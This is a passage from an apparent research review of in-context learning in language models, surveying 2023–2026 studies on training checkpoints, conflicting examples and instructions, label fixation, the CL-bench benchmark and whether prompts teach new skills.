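Two studies from 2026 examined released checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a test with invented words. The prompt shows that "small" adds the ending -il, "big" adds -or, "one" adds -um and "many" adds -nak. It also shows three of the four combinations, including `big one zud = zud-or-um`. For the fourth, `big many wug`, combining the endings gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the nearest example gives "wug-or-um".

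Of 17 models, six strongly favoured the copied answer and eight the correct one. Size didn't explain the difference, since Pythia 12B copied and Qwen3 1.7B didn't. To find what controlled the answer, the researchers blocked the model's attention to either the ending in the nearest example or the word "many" in the question. In OLMo 2 7B, the nearest example had the larger effect until between 336 and 630 billion tokens of training, when "many" overtook it. Yet the model didn't beat chance when choosing among the four combinations until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and couldn't write the missing word unaided until about 3.6 trillion. A model can evidently begin to use the right part of the prompt long before its accuracy improves.

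*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found much less orderly progress. One of its prompts contains arithmetic problems whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model will answer 4 if it copies the pattern and 8 if it does the arithmetic. OLMo 3 32B was right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable throughout.

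The underlying probabilities swung too, so this wasn't just an effect of counting answers as right or wrong. One more training step hardly changed the probabilities, and averaging five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. Wen and colleagues think that simple mechanisms compete with general ones for limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of training may determine which kind prevails. Larger models generalised more often but had the same trouble on harder tasks.

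These swings are a reason for some caution about the exact timing of events in any one run, including Yang and colleagues' timing for OLMo 2, because a checkpoint 20 billion tokens earlier or later might give a different result. However, the tests are different, and two other series of checkpoints clearly showed the same order of events. A few showed reversals along the way.

### Beyond worked examples

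Most of these experiments test few-shot learning or something close to it. Chan, Singh and their colleagues tested networks with labelled images, and every task in Chen and colleagues' evaluation included solved examples. Olsson and colleagues' score measures any use of context, but it can't distinguish following instructions from repeating names.

Wen and colleagues also tested roles by giving models about a hundred questions and answers from the life of an unnamed historical figure. One was Hitler, and the clues included the alias "Wolf" and a dog called Blondi. From two trillion training tokens onwards, OLMo 3 32B gave the right name about 90% of the time. But its accuracy on further questions, such as the name of the character's doctor, varied between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next. Recognising a character and answering consistently as that character therefore seem to develop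 separately. The experiment doesn't show which features of the training text produced either ability.

Yang and colleagues' training experiments suggest that practice in one use of context may not spread to all the others. They trained SmolLM2 1.7B on artificial documents that define word endings and then require the model to supply them, and it learned to combine endings correctly. They also rewrote real documents into exercises that define labels and then use them. These helped models follow prompts that gave labels new meanings, but didn't change results on the word-endings test. A billion extra tokens of natural passages that define a term and use it later didn't help with the endings either, though OLMo 2 changed over hundreds of billions of tokens, which is far more text. Chen and colleagues' copying result suggests that practice can transfer, so how far it does probably depends on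 how similar the tasks are.

The proposed link to ordinary language is easy to imagine for roles. In novels, interviews and forum threads, people's later words often fit their earlier ones, so a model that keeps track of who is speaking will predict those words better. The link is harder to see for exploration. Agreement, pronouns and parallel sentences teach a model to use information already in the text, whereas exploration requires choosing actions because information is missing. The idea that exploration has the same origins as grammatical ability is still a conjecture.

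## Do the cues in one context help or hinder one another?

Most experiments so far gave the model one kind of cue, such as a list of examples, an instruction or a number series, but an ordinary context mixes several kinds. Partway through a long conversation, an assistant's context may contain a system prompt, several finished tasks, a few worked examples and a new request, and these cues sometimes conflict.

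When cues disagree, a model could weigh them all as evidence about what to do next, as in Bigelow and colleagues' equation, where the effects of examples and steering add up. Or separate mechanisms could each produce their own answer, for instance one that follows instructions and one that copies earlier text. We can't tell which happened from a wrong answer alone, because a learner that weighs evidence also goes wrong when the evidence is misleading. Whether the order of the examples affects the answer is a better clue. If all the examples come from one fixed task, their order contains no information, so a learner that weighs them properly should ignore it.

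### Earlier tasks that help

In *Meta-in-context learning in large language models*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 five tasks in a single prompt. Each task was a "machine" that turned an input x into an output y = ax + b, plus a little noise, and the model saw up to five input-output pairs per machine. The slope a was usually near −2 and the intercept b near −100. The researchers chose these values to contrast with GPT-3's initial predictions, which were rising lines with positive values.

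The squared error of GPT-3's predictions fell with each example within a task and from one task to the next. An extra task reduced the error a little less than half as much as an extra example did. The researchers also had the model predict a new machine's outputs before it had seen any examples from that machine. After two tasks it predicted lines that sloped downward, and after three it predicted an intercept near −100.

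One of their prompts shows why this helps. The fifth machine's first example is x = 52, y = −209. Any number of lines pass through that point, so a learner would normally need a second example to find the slope. But a learner that expects an intercept of −100 from the earlier machines can calculate the slope as (−209 + 100)/52 ≈ −2.1 and predict an output of about −138 for x = 18. The next example in the prompt is x = 18, y = −138.

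Coda-Forno and colleagues call this meta-in-context learning. They also found it with slot machines, where GPT-3 played in five "casinos", each with a different pair of machines. Its estimate of the average reward was about 545 points before the first casino and about 6.5 by the end, much closer to the true average of zero. After four casinos it did as well as a greedy player. It improved mainly by choosing the machine with better results so far more consistently, and only slightly by exploring more.

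On prediction problems from 42 real datasets, most of the benefit from earlier tasks appeared before the model saw the first example of a new one, because it had learned what range of values to expect. This gave the model a better starting point, which is different from learning faster afterwards. GPT-4 showed the same effect but did slightly worse overall than GPT-3.

All this looks like one mechanism that weighs evidence and uses earlier tasks to form expectations about later ones. But GPT-3 might instead have produced numbers similar to those already in the prompt. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by testing much larger inputs. At x = 250, a model that had learned the typical slope and intercept would predict about −600, whereas one that imitated earlier outputs would stay near −200.

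### Earlier tasks that get in the way

Rød and colleagues tested what happens when the rule changes partway through a prompt without warning. They trained 12-layer transformers on linear functions of two numbers, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and on quadratic functions, which square the two numbers first. No training sequence mixed the two kinds. In the main test, the prompt contained up to 20 linear examples, then up to 20 quadratic ones, then a quadratic question.

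Without any linear examples, the error was almost zero once the prompt had more than two quadratic ones. Linear examples generally raised the error, and additional quadratic examples lowered it again, by less each time. Rød and colleagues present the sizes of these effects only as graphs. Recovery also depended on training order. Models trained first on linear functions and then only on quadratic ones recovered fastest, but they did much worse when the prompt switched from quadratic to linear. Models trained on both in random order recovered least, and they hardly improved after a long run of linear examples.

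Rød and colleagues call the effect context stickiness, but a learner that treats all the examples as one task would show much the same pattern. Suppose a prompt contains two examples of y = 2x, at x = 1 and x = 2, and then two of y = 3x² at the same points. Fitting one curve y = cx² to all four by least squares gives c ≈ 2.0 instead of 3. Two more quadratic examples raise c to 2.4, the next two to 2.5 and the next two to 2.6. The old examples still affect the fit, and each new pair changes it less. The transformers' training included no switches between tasks, so it did not reward learning a better method.

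Scattering the linear examples among the quadratic ones would test whether the model fits all the examples at once or keeps to whichever task came first. The error would stay the same in the first case and change in the second. Training on sequences that occasionally switch tasks would show whether the model then stops keeping to the first task.

### Long sequences of related tasks

Successive tasks in real work usually share some features and differ in others. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains six sequences of such tasks, 301 tasks in all. They include fixing bugs in the same software, answering questions about an unfamiliar database and playing poker against opponents with fixed habits. A system can't know the opponents' habits or the database's odd naming rules from training, so it has to learn them as it works through the tasks.

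The researchers run each system once with its history and once with a fresh start for every task. They then calculate

gain = (reward with history − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

In one sequence, the system has to list all the transmitters on a radio band, including any that are currently silent. GPT-5.4 scored 46.2 out of 90 when it kept the earlier scans and 19.8 when it didn't. Keeping them therefore raised its score by 26.4 points, or 38% of the 70.2 points it could have gained.

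The table shows average gains over all six sequences, as currently listed on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page. The plain context system keeps the whole conversation, while the notepad system has the model keep its own notes. The other systems extract memories, keep a playbook or compress the conversation as it grows.

| Model | Plain context | Notepad | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
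| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.1% | 18.2% | Claude Code 24.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.9% | 15.6% | Mem0 22.4%, Codex 12.0%, ACE 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.5% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.6% | 8.1% | – |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems. That is a fair summary for ACE, which was also the most expensive system, but Mem0 gained more than plain context with GPT-5.4, and so did the notepad with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper's margins of error run from about 3 to 9 percentage points, so most of these differences could be noise. The table includes no models newer than Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. The results do show that adding a memory system does not guarantee better learning.

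A history can also do harm. At poker, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the unit of betting) over 120 hands when it started each hand afresh and 340 with plain context, but only 115 when it kept a notepad. In the sales sequence, one agent decided that it had been predicting too many king-size beds in New York and forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. When its overall score slipped from 0.945 to 0.936, it let that latest result outweigh everything it had seen before and forecast growth from 321 to 580 instead.

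This could happen because the model weighs the cues poorly, or because old material keeps influencing it even when it has good reason to discard that material. Researchers could test this with the database sequence, in which a migration halfway through makes some earlier facts obsolete. They could tell the model exactly what had changed, then compare its answers with those it gives when the obsolete facts are deleted. If the answers were equally good, the model had only lacked evidence. If they were still worse with the obsolete facts present, the old text was interfering.

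Repetition doesn't guarantee improvement either. Epoch AI had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 play the card game Earthborne Rangers up to 30 times, and encouraged them to take notes and learn from mistakes. Their scores did not improve and stayed far below an expert human's 20 out of 21.

### Labels that crowd out the answer

Examples can also interfere within a single task. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave base models eight short descriptions with labels, such as "barks, fetches sticks: dog", and then a new description to label. When all eight labels were "cat" and the new animal was a dog, Qwen3 8B scored 0%, compared with 86% when the labels were split evenly between "cat" and "dog". Five smaller models fell to between 0% and 12%. Three of those had shown little ability even with balanced labels, scoring 51% to 56% where guessing gives 50%.

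Liu then replaced the labels with a mixture of five nonsense words, including "foo", "vex" and "orb". The four models tested put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu concludes that models treat the labels in the examples as a complete list of possible answers, and that retrieving a label from this list overrides inference about what the input means.

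The evidence against weighing is weaker than it looks. If each animal in a prompt is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, eight "cat" labels in a row have a probability of 1/256 under the rule "name the animal" and 1 under the rule "always write cat". A good learner should therefore take the second rule seriously, as Liu acknowledges. The nonsense labels are meant to rule out this explanation because no sensible concept fits them, but a person who had read eight nonsense words in that position would also be unlikely to answer "dog".

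Liu also found that the middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B almost always favoured the right animal before later layers switched to the wrong label. But both accounts predict this, because a model has to recognise the dog before it can apply any labelling rule.

Models can also give a correct label that is missing from the examples. In a version with four animals, Liu left "dog" out of the examples, and the probability of "dog" fell substantially, but Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 8B still answered "dog" correctly 44% and 46% of the time.

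The effect of position is harder to explain as weighing. A single "dog" example raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came last of the eight, and made no difference when it came first. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, found a milder version in four models with up to eight billion parameters. The models had to infer a rule, such as which arithmetic operation an unfamiliar symbol stood for, and one example followed the wrong rule. Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58, depending partly on where the bad example stood. It still fell when the other seven examples were good. On the arithmetic task, 81% of the answers that Qwen3 4B changed from right to wrong used the bad example's operation.

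Jiao and colleagues detected both rules in the models' middle layers, but found a strong preference between them only in late layers. Switching off a few attention heads improved performance by more than 10%. Some of these heads gave too much weight to particular positions. The models evidently weighted equally good examples unequally, whether or not that counts as a second mechanism.

A learner that expects rules to change should rely most on the latest example. Before the test, researchers could therefore give the model several tasks in which the rule either changes often or never changes. If the model's preference for the last example grew after frequent changes and shrank after none, the model would be weighing evidence. The preference would change much less if the model were simply copying recent labels.

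### When an instruction and the examples disagree

*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tests models on instructions that conflict with examples. In one version, a user tells the model to answer every question with "USA". The researchers then insert up to 50 replies in which the assistant answers "EU", and the model has to answer the next question. Other versions ask the model to translate into Russian after replies in French, or to write casually after formal replies.

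The table shows how often five of the 13 models followed the instruction, averaged over conversations with between one and 50 contrary replies.

| Model | Fixed reply, such as "USA" | Varied replies, such as translations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 10% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 19% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% |

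With fixed replies, a model's general ability didn't predict whether it would follow the instruction. The number and variety of contrary replies mattered more. Models followed instructions best when there were few contrary replies, though in some models a single one was enough to override the instruction. They also followed instructions better when the replies varied, but not because varied replies required more attention to the question. Sorting questions into "science" and "humanities" requires such attention but produces one-word replies, and models followed instructions as poorly there as with "USA". They did much better when the replies were a few sentences of facts unrelated to the question.

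Whether a model followed an instruction could also depend on the instruction's content. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87% of fixed-reply instructions that agreed with its training, such as one to state that the earth is round, but only 6% of those that conflicted with it. Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.2's score from 57% to 92% with varied replies, and Hermes 4 70B's from 2% to 68% with fixed ones.

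A single mechanism that weighs evidence could explain much of this. If a user asks for "USA", receives "EU" fifty times and keeps asking questions without complaint, perhaps "EU" is acceptable. But Hermes sometimes reached the instructed answer in its reasoning and then gave the other one, which looks more like two processes in conflict. *Who is In Charge?* likewise reports that a model registers conflicts between instructions early in its processing, even when its output does not reflect which instruction has priority.

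Having the user object to every "EU" could help separate these explanations. Each exchange would add evidence for the instruction, so a model that weighed this evidence would become more likely to write "USA". Each repetition would still push a mechanism that continues patterns towards "EU".

One sentence can sometimes override an instruction. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5 14B to interpret one word as another, using 870 word pairs. When told that "letter" means "mouse", the model completed sentences like "The cat chased the tiny gray…" with "letter" 59% of the time, up from 0%. The researchers then inserted a sentence that used one of the two words.

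| Instruction | Inserted sentence | Effect on the instructed answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Letter" means "mouse" | The letter eats crumbs | Almost none |
| "Letter" means "mouse" | The mouse eats crumbs | Reversed |
| "Mouse" means "letter" | The letter eats crumbs | Reversed |
| "Mouse" means "letter" | The mouse eats crumbs | Weakened |

The inserted sentences had little effect without an instruction. Goworek and Dubossarsky suggest that the model reconciles the two sources, treating the redefinition as open to revision. They also note that words already in the prompt may simply become more likely to appear again. This could explain both reversals, since the model moved towards the word in the inserted sentence each time. It can't easily explain the last row, where the sentence contained "mouse" but the probability of "mouse" fell. A useful control would be a sentence such as "'Mouse' has five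 letters", which repeats the word without giving evidence about its meaning.

### Order and format

Preferring the later of two conflicting instructions is often reasonable, because people change their minds. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested 50 scenarios in which a developer's instruction conflicted with another one. When the prompt contained little else, OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed the developer's instruction, which came first, 76% to 85% of the time. When the researchers embedded the same instructions in realistic documents and notes, this fell to between 46% and 70%, so the extra text changed which instruction the models followed. Across all the models, the later instruction was followed more than half the time in 25 of 26 combinations of model and reasoning mode.

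Early models were extremely sensitive to format, which should matter even less than order. Sclar and colleagues found that subtle formatting changes could move Llama 2 13B's few-shot accuracy by up to 76 percentage points (cited in *EvalSafetyGap*, 2026). In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity came from rigid scoring, which may mark a correct answer wrong because the model used a synonym. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and found that modern models were more robust than people had thought.

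Some sensitivity remains, however. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on a general-knowledge test by about 2%. That is far less than 76 points, but such changes shifted scores enough to reorder rankings of leading models. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) found sharp differences among four post-trained models. Adding examples may not fix this. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025), three examples helped 15 of 20 models follow simple instructions better, but the overall gain wasn't statistically significant, and changing the style of the answer labels still affected the results. None of these studies measures how much the order of few-shot examples affects the leading models of late 2026.

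Even typing errors could be evidence that a careless answer should follow, since careless questions in the training text may often have had careless answers. Typing errors also split words into unfamiliar tokens, which could make a question harder for the model to interpret, whatever it inferred about the writer. Telling the model that a careful expert typed the question on a broken keyboard would remove the first problem but not the second.

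## Does the model learn something new, or recognise what it already knows?

Ten yes-or-no answers can make a model adopt a persona because training has already taught it which opinions go together. A sceptic could say that all in-context learning works this way, and that the prompt only selects a task the model already learned in training.

A model may need only a few examples to select a task it learned in training. If it learned 1,000 tasks, picking one takes about ten bits (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10), so ten examples with yes-or-no labels can be enough. But selection can't explain learning random labels. If a prompt labels 50 invented words "yes" or "no" at random, the labels contain 50 bits that aren't in the weights, and seeing ten of them gives no information about the other forty.

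*The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) assumes that pretraining text is a mixture of latent tasks, and proves that a model can then pick up these tasks from a limited number of examples. It concludes that in-context learning in this setting is more about identifying a task than learning it. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption, since every task in the proof was already part of the training mixture. *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* (2025) looks at tasks outside the training mixture and finds that a model tends to apply whichever function from its training gives a low error on the prompt. For example, a model trained only on straight lines and sine waves would fit a parabola with one or the other.

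Selecting from what it already knows limits a model less when the stored family of functions is very large. Garg and colleagues trained transformers only on linear functions, yet the models worked out coefficients that matched no function from their training. They also found that this could still work when the kind of prompt changed, and when the inputs in the examples differed from the input in the question. The models recognised the family but had to estimate the particular function from the prompt.

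### Wrong labels that do little harm

The best-known evidence that models recognise what they already know comes from older language models. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six models, the largest of them GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 demonstrations in each prompt. Replacing every label with a random one from the same set, so that a positive film review might be labelled "negative", lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points in nearly all cases. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

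Other parts of the demonstrations mattered more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels from inputs in the usual way. The examples apparently indicated the kind of input text and the allowed answers. Scores also hardly improved after eight demonstrations, whereas a model learning how inputs relate to labels should have kept improving with more.

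Random labels are a fairly weak test, however, because with two possible labels, about half of the 16 examples support the usual rule and half contradict it. Together they provide no net evidence against the rule to a learner that already favours it. Min and colleagues therefore also tried labels that were always wrong. The six-billion-parameter GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification but still did better than with no demonstrations. On multiple choice, it kept 97% of the benefit of correct examples.

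One of the six models, MetaICL, had received extra training on few-shot prompts, and random labels lowered its score by less than one point. Its training datasets probably had ordinary labels, so it could do well on them by recognising each task, which would explain the small drop. Santoro and colleagues had prevented this strategy in their character task by reshuffling the labels in every episode.

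### Separating the two abilities

Changing the labels in different ways can show whether a model recognises a task or learns it. The table shows what a model with only one of these abilities would produce on film reviews.

| Labels in the prompt | Only recognises the task | Only learns the pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Right | Right |
| Random | Right | No better than guessing |
| Reversed | Keeps to the usual labels | Reverses its answers |
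| "Foo" and "bar" | No better than guessing | Right |

In 2023, Pan and colleagues separated recognising a task from learning one in this way. The same year, Wei and colleagues found that larger models could follow reversed or arbitrary labels. Together these results contradicted the strongest reading of the random-label experiment, that models never use the pairing of inputs with labels. But all this work used models that are now several years old.

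Much smaller models can now learn a pairing from the prompt, as Gao and Gao's model did with "foo" and "bar". Bigelow and colleagues also got a model to follow swapped labels. This took many extra examples, which makes sense if the prompt has to outweigh a habit from training. None of these experiments tested swapped labels on a leading model of late 2026.

### A formal test of learning

In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) starts from a mathematical definition. It comes from the "probably approximately correct" framework, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner f sees examples from a distribution P and has to reproduce a hidden labelling rule. Someone then draws a test set E from a distribution Q, and f has learned the rule if

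Pr[error(f, E) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

where the error is the share of cases that f labels wrongly. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, for example, f must get at least 90% of the cases right with a probability of at least 95%.

The definition doesn't restrict how a learner learns. It can adjust its weights, or take in examples through a prompt and leave the weights unchanged. De Wynter therefore treats the model and its prompt together as the learner, and concludes that in-context learning is mathematically a form of learning. This shows only that the definition can apply to a prompted model. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular model meets it on a particular task.

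The test is also stricter than in the standard framework, where test cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Here the learner must handle test cases from a distribution Q that differs from the examples' distribution P.

De Wynter's formalism also predicts that the wording of an instruction should matter less as examples accumulate. It treats the probability of a correct label as a product, with one factor for the instruction and one for each example. With 100 examples, the instruction is one factor out of 101. This assumes that the instruction carries about as much weight as a single example, but a clear instruction for a familiar task might well carry more.

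### Nine tasks with exact rules

The experiments used problems from theoretical computer science, written with as little natural language as possible. Most can be solved by a finite-state automaton, a machine that reads its input once and stores only its current state, one of a fixed number. The stack and reversal problems also require memory that can grow.

De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE with between 0 and 100 examples, collecting 1.89 million predictions per model. The table gives the average accuracy across models for the prompt and number of examples that worked best. The last column gives the accuracy of the best of three conventional methods: decision trees, nearest neighbours and a small neural network.

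| Task | What the model must work out | Language models | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | Does the string contain "abcabb"? | 94% | 87% |
| Hamiltonian path | Does the path visit every node exactly once? | 89% | – |
| Vending machine, check | Is the final balance right? | 81% | 84% |
| Parity | Is the number of zeros even? | 80% | 95% |
| Maze, complete | Do the moves join two parts of a path? | 77% | – |
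| Stack | Do the operations produce this string? | 73% | 72% |
| Maze, solve | Do the moves lead from start to exit? | 63% | – |
| Reversal | Is one string the other backwards? | 61% | 72% |
| Vending machine, sum | What is the final balance? | 16% | – |

Guessing would score about 50% on every task except the last. A perfect learner would score 95%, because de Wynter mislabelled 5% of the cases to check for memorisation.

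In seven of the nine tasks, the best result came with 50 or 100 examples, whereas in Min and colleagues' experiments the gains levelled off at eight. This suggests that the examples did more than identify a familiar task. When the words of the instruction were replaced with random ones, accuracy started low, sometimes at zero, but with enough examples it came close to the accuracy with a sensible instruction, so the models must have got most of the task from the examples. They could still have recognised a standard problem in them, since parity and string reversal are common textbook exercises.

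The conventional methods did better on three of the five tasks where de Wynter tried them, but they had 2,000 training examples, while the language models had at most 100. The comparison shows that a prompted model is no substitute for a method trained on many examples, but it doesn't show which learns more from the same amount of data.

### Where accuracy broke down

De Wynter generated test sets whose probabilities differed increasingly from those of the examples, in four steps up to a difference of 0.85. Accuracy fell as the difference grew, with the largest drop on the reversal task. The fitted decline was almost three times as steep for chain-of-thought prompts, where the model writes out steps before its answer, as for the other main prompting styles.

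De Wynter concludes that in-context learning picks up statistical regularities in the prompt and is not a robust way to learn. There are two reasons to be cautious about this conclusion. The conventional methods also got worse under these shifts on every task except parity, so by a strict standard decision trees don't learn robustly either. The main scores also counted unreadable answers as wrong. When de Wynter excluded these answers, the special weakness of chain-of-thought prompts became hard to see, so part of it may come from models not following the required format.

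The uneven results across tasks are harder to explain away. Pattern matching and maze solving need the same simple kind of machine, but the models scored 31 points higher on pattern matching. Scores on the vending-machine sum stayed near 16% however many examples the prompt contained. If the models had a general method for extracting rules from examples, their scores on similar tasks should have been closer.

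The labels in the examples again mattered surprisingly little. GPT-4o did as well or better on average, though less consistently, when every example had a negative label. In Liu's experiment with cats and dogs, by contrast, eight identical labels reduced a base model's accuracy to zero. Liu used smaller base models, and most of de Wynter's prompts included a description of the task, which may have kept GPT-4o's accuracy from falling.

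None of the four models reasons at length by default. De Wynter expects reasoning models to do better on these tasks but still be sensitive to shifts and perform unevenly across tasks.

### Knowledge that isn't in the weights

Invented facts are a better test of learning than textbook problems, because a model can't have stored them. Dou and colleagues based their idea of context learning on CL-bench, a benchmark released in February 2026. It has 500 contexts, 1,899 tasks and 31,607 grading criteria. Experts invented some of the material, made some by altering real content such as scientific definitions, and took the rest from obscure or very recent documents. Each context and its tasks took about 20 hours to prepare.

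| What the context supplies | Average length in tokens | Average of ten models | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge, such as a new financial instrument | 8,300 | 18% | 25% |
| A system of rules, such as a game or programming language | 12,200 | 17% | 24% |
| A procedure, such as a product manual | 8,500 | 19% | 24% |
| Data or a simulated environment | 16,700 | 12% | 18% |

The ten models solved 17.2% of the tasks overall, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. A model solved fewer than 1% without the contexts, so models can use facts they didn't learn in training.

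Dou and colleagues take the low scores in the last row to show that discovering a law in data is harder than applying a stated rule. This is true of the averages, but GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks that used experimental data, such as measurements of electrons in a magnetic field, which is above its overall score. Observational data and simulated environments lowered the category's average. The category also had the longest contexts, and every model did worse as the input grew.

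### Why the scores are so low

A task counts as solved only if the answer meets every criterion, and there are about 17 per task. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, found that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual criteria while fully solving 22.55% of the tasks. (If it met each criterion independently with a probability of 0.76, it would solve a task with 17 criteria only about 1% of the time, so its failures must cluster in certain tasks.)

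In many of the failed tasks (281), the answer missed exactly one criterion. About three-quarters of those criteria concerned a local requirement, such as a format, an order of steps or a prescribed label, rather than a fact. In one example, the context requires the exact warning "Sequence_Gap_Warning" whenever an event number is missing from a log. A model that detects the missing number but words the warning differently gets no credit for the task.

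About three-quarters of these local requirements could not be inferred from the user's question, but nearly all were in the context. The best of twelve existing methods for retrieving or checking information raised the score by less than one point. Zhong and colleagues instead had the model list the context's requirements, write an answer, check it against the list and fix any violations. This raised GPT-5.1's score to 28.14%. Lists made for other tasks lowered the score below its starting point, so extra work alone doesn't explain the gain.

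Si, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Context to Skills*, got a similar gain with a different method. One copy of a model wrote practice questions about a context, another tried to answer them, and a third graded the answers. After each round, the system rewrote a short set of rules and procedures to address the mistakes. Adding these rules to the prompt raised GPT-5.1's score from 21.1% to 25.8%, with no change to its weights. In both studies, the model could extract information that it had failed to use when answering directly.

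The 76% figure shouldn't be taken as a measure of how much a model learned, either. Models may easily meet some criteria without the context, and the result of under 1% without the context counts only complete solutions.

CL-bench scores from 2026 don't yet show how well the newest models do. In June, LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, listed 20.5% for MiniMax M3. The 28.14% came in July from a model released in 2025. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly, so CL-bench may no longer be as hard for the best models either.

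### When the context contradicts stored knowledge

Some CL-bench contexts contradict what a model learned in training, but the benchmark doesn't separately measure the effect of these contradictions. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) isolate it with images in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. A model shown a peacock with three legs and asked how many are visible often answers "two". It may be unable to count them or may be recalling how many legs a peacock normally has.

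The researchers altered pictures of animals, road signs and other objects so that the usual answer was wrong, and tested the models on both altered and normal pictures. They gave the models up to 32 worked examples with other pictures, with each label equally common. With 16 examples, the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, improved by 27.2 percentage points on altered pictures but by only 2.9 on normal ones. If the examples had taught only the answer format, the model should have improved about equally on both.

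A simplified version of the study's model makes the explanation clearer. Suppose that the model counts the legs with probability w and otherwise recalls the usual number. On an altered picture, recall is always wrong, so

P(correct) = w × a

where a is the accuracy of its counting. If a is 0.9 (an invented figure) and examples raise w from 0.2 to 0.8, accuracy rises from 18% to 72%. But if a is only 0.4, accuracy can't exceed 40% however good the examples are.

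Wang and colleagues tested this limit with plain shapes, for which there is no usual number to recall. Examples did not reliably help models count between 8 and 16 shapes, and for some numbers they made the answers worse. In another test, they gave no examples but blocked the parts of the image that the model had encoded as, say, "peacock", and Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy at counting legs rose by 14.2 points. Evidently the model could already count legs correctly in some of the cases it had been getting wrong, and the examples mainly led it to use that ability.

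Smaller models benefited less, and shuffling the labels in their examples barely changed their answers. On the counting task, the gains came with a drop of 6 to 7 points in the two largest models' accuracy on normal animals. Examples with altered animals may have biased them too strongly toward unusual leg counts.

### Which kinds of novelty are established

New facts are the clearest case of learning something new, because a model can't work out the laws of an invented country by selecting among stored tasks. It is also well established that models can learn new pairings of familiar things, such as "foo" for a pleasant evening, and new members of a known family, such as a linear function with coefficients the model has never encountered. In all these cases, the model gets the information from the context and already has a way of using it in its weights. Dou and colleagues make the same distinction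 between new knowledge in the context and the model's existing ability to reason about it.

Models can handle new combinations of rules, but less reliably. In a test by Yang, Guo and colleagues with invented word endings, some models just copied the nearest example.

The evidence doesn't show that a prompt can give a model a basic skill it lacks altogether. Examples didn't make the vision-language models reliable at counting larger numbers of shapes, and a hundred examples didn't teach de Wynter's models to add up a vending machine's balance. These failures don't prove it's impossible, since the models might have needed more examples or a better explanation. A success would also be hard to interpret, because nobody can list every skill a large model learned in training. A fairer test would be to train a model from scratch on text that never uses a particular operation, such as multiplication,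 and then explain the operation in a prompt. If the model then multiplied by repeated addition, it would be combining skills it already had, as children usually do when they start to multiply.

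## Can what was learned in context be put to other uses?

A model that learns a rule from its context may be able to use it only in the form in which it appeared. Lampinen and colleagues suggest testing this alongside two other kinds of generalisation, by varying what the model has to learn, how the context presents it, or how the model has to apply it. Suppose a prompt pairs each of several numbers with the next number up. A researcher could replace this function with an unfamiliar one, describe it in words instead of giving examples, or keep the examples and ask which input gives 8.

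Hill and colleagues' agent faced this last kind of change, since it learned names from objects and then had to find objects from their names. Lampinen and colleagues propose harder versions. For example, an agent could learn that "dax" means red and "blicket" means cube, and then have to find "the daxet".

### From numbers to stations and presidents

Lampinen and colleagues illustrate flexible use with a conversation. They gave Google's Gemini Pro three examples, f(24) = 25, f(3) = 4 and f(176) = 177, and asked for f("c"). It answered "d". When they said that f(X) was "p", it inferred that X was "o". For a passenger travelling east on London's District Line, it gave f(South Kensington) as Sloane Square, the next station.

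They then defined g(X) as f(f(X)) and asked for g(Liverpool Street), going west on the Central Line. Gemini started with Bethnal Green, which is to the east. After a hint about directions, it found the right stations, Bank and then St Paul's. It also guessed that g(Richard Nixon) was Jimmy Carter, with Gerald Ford in between.

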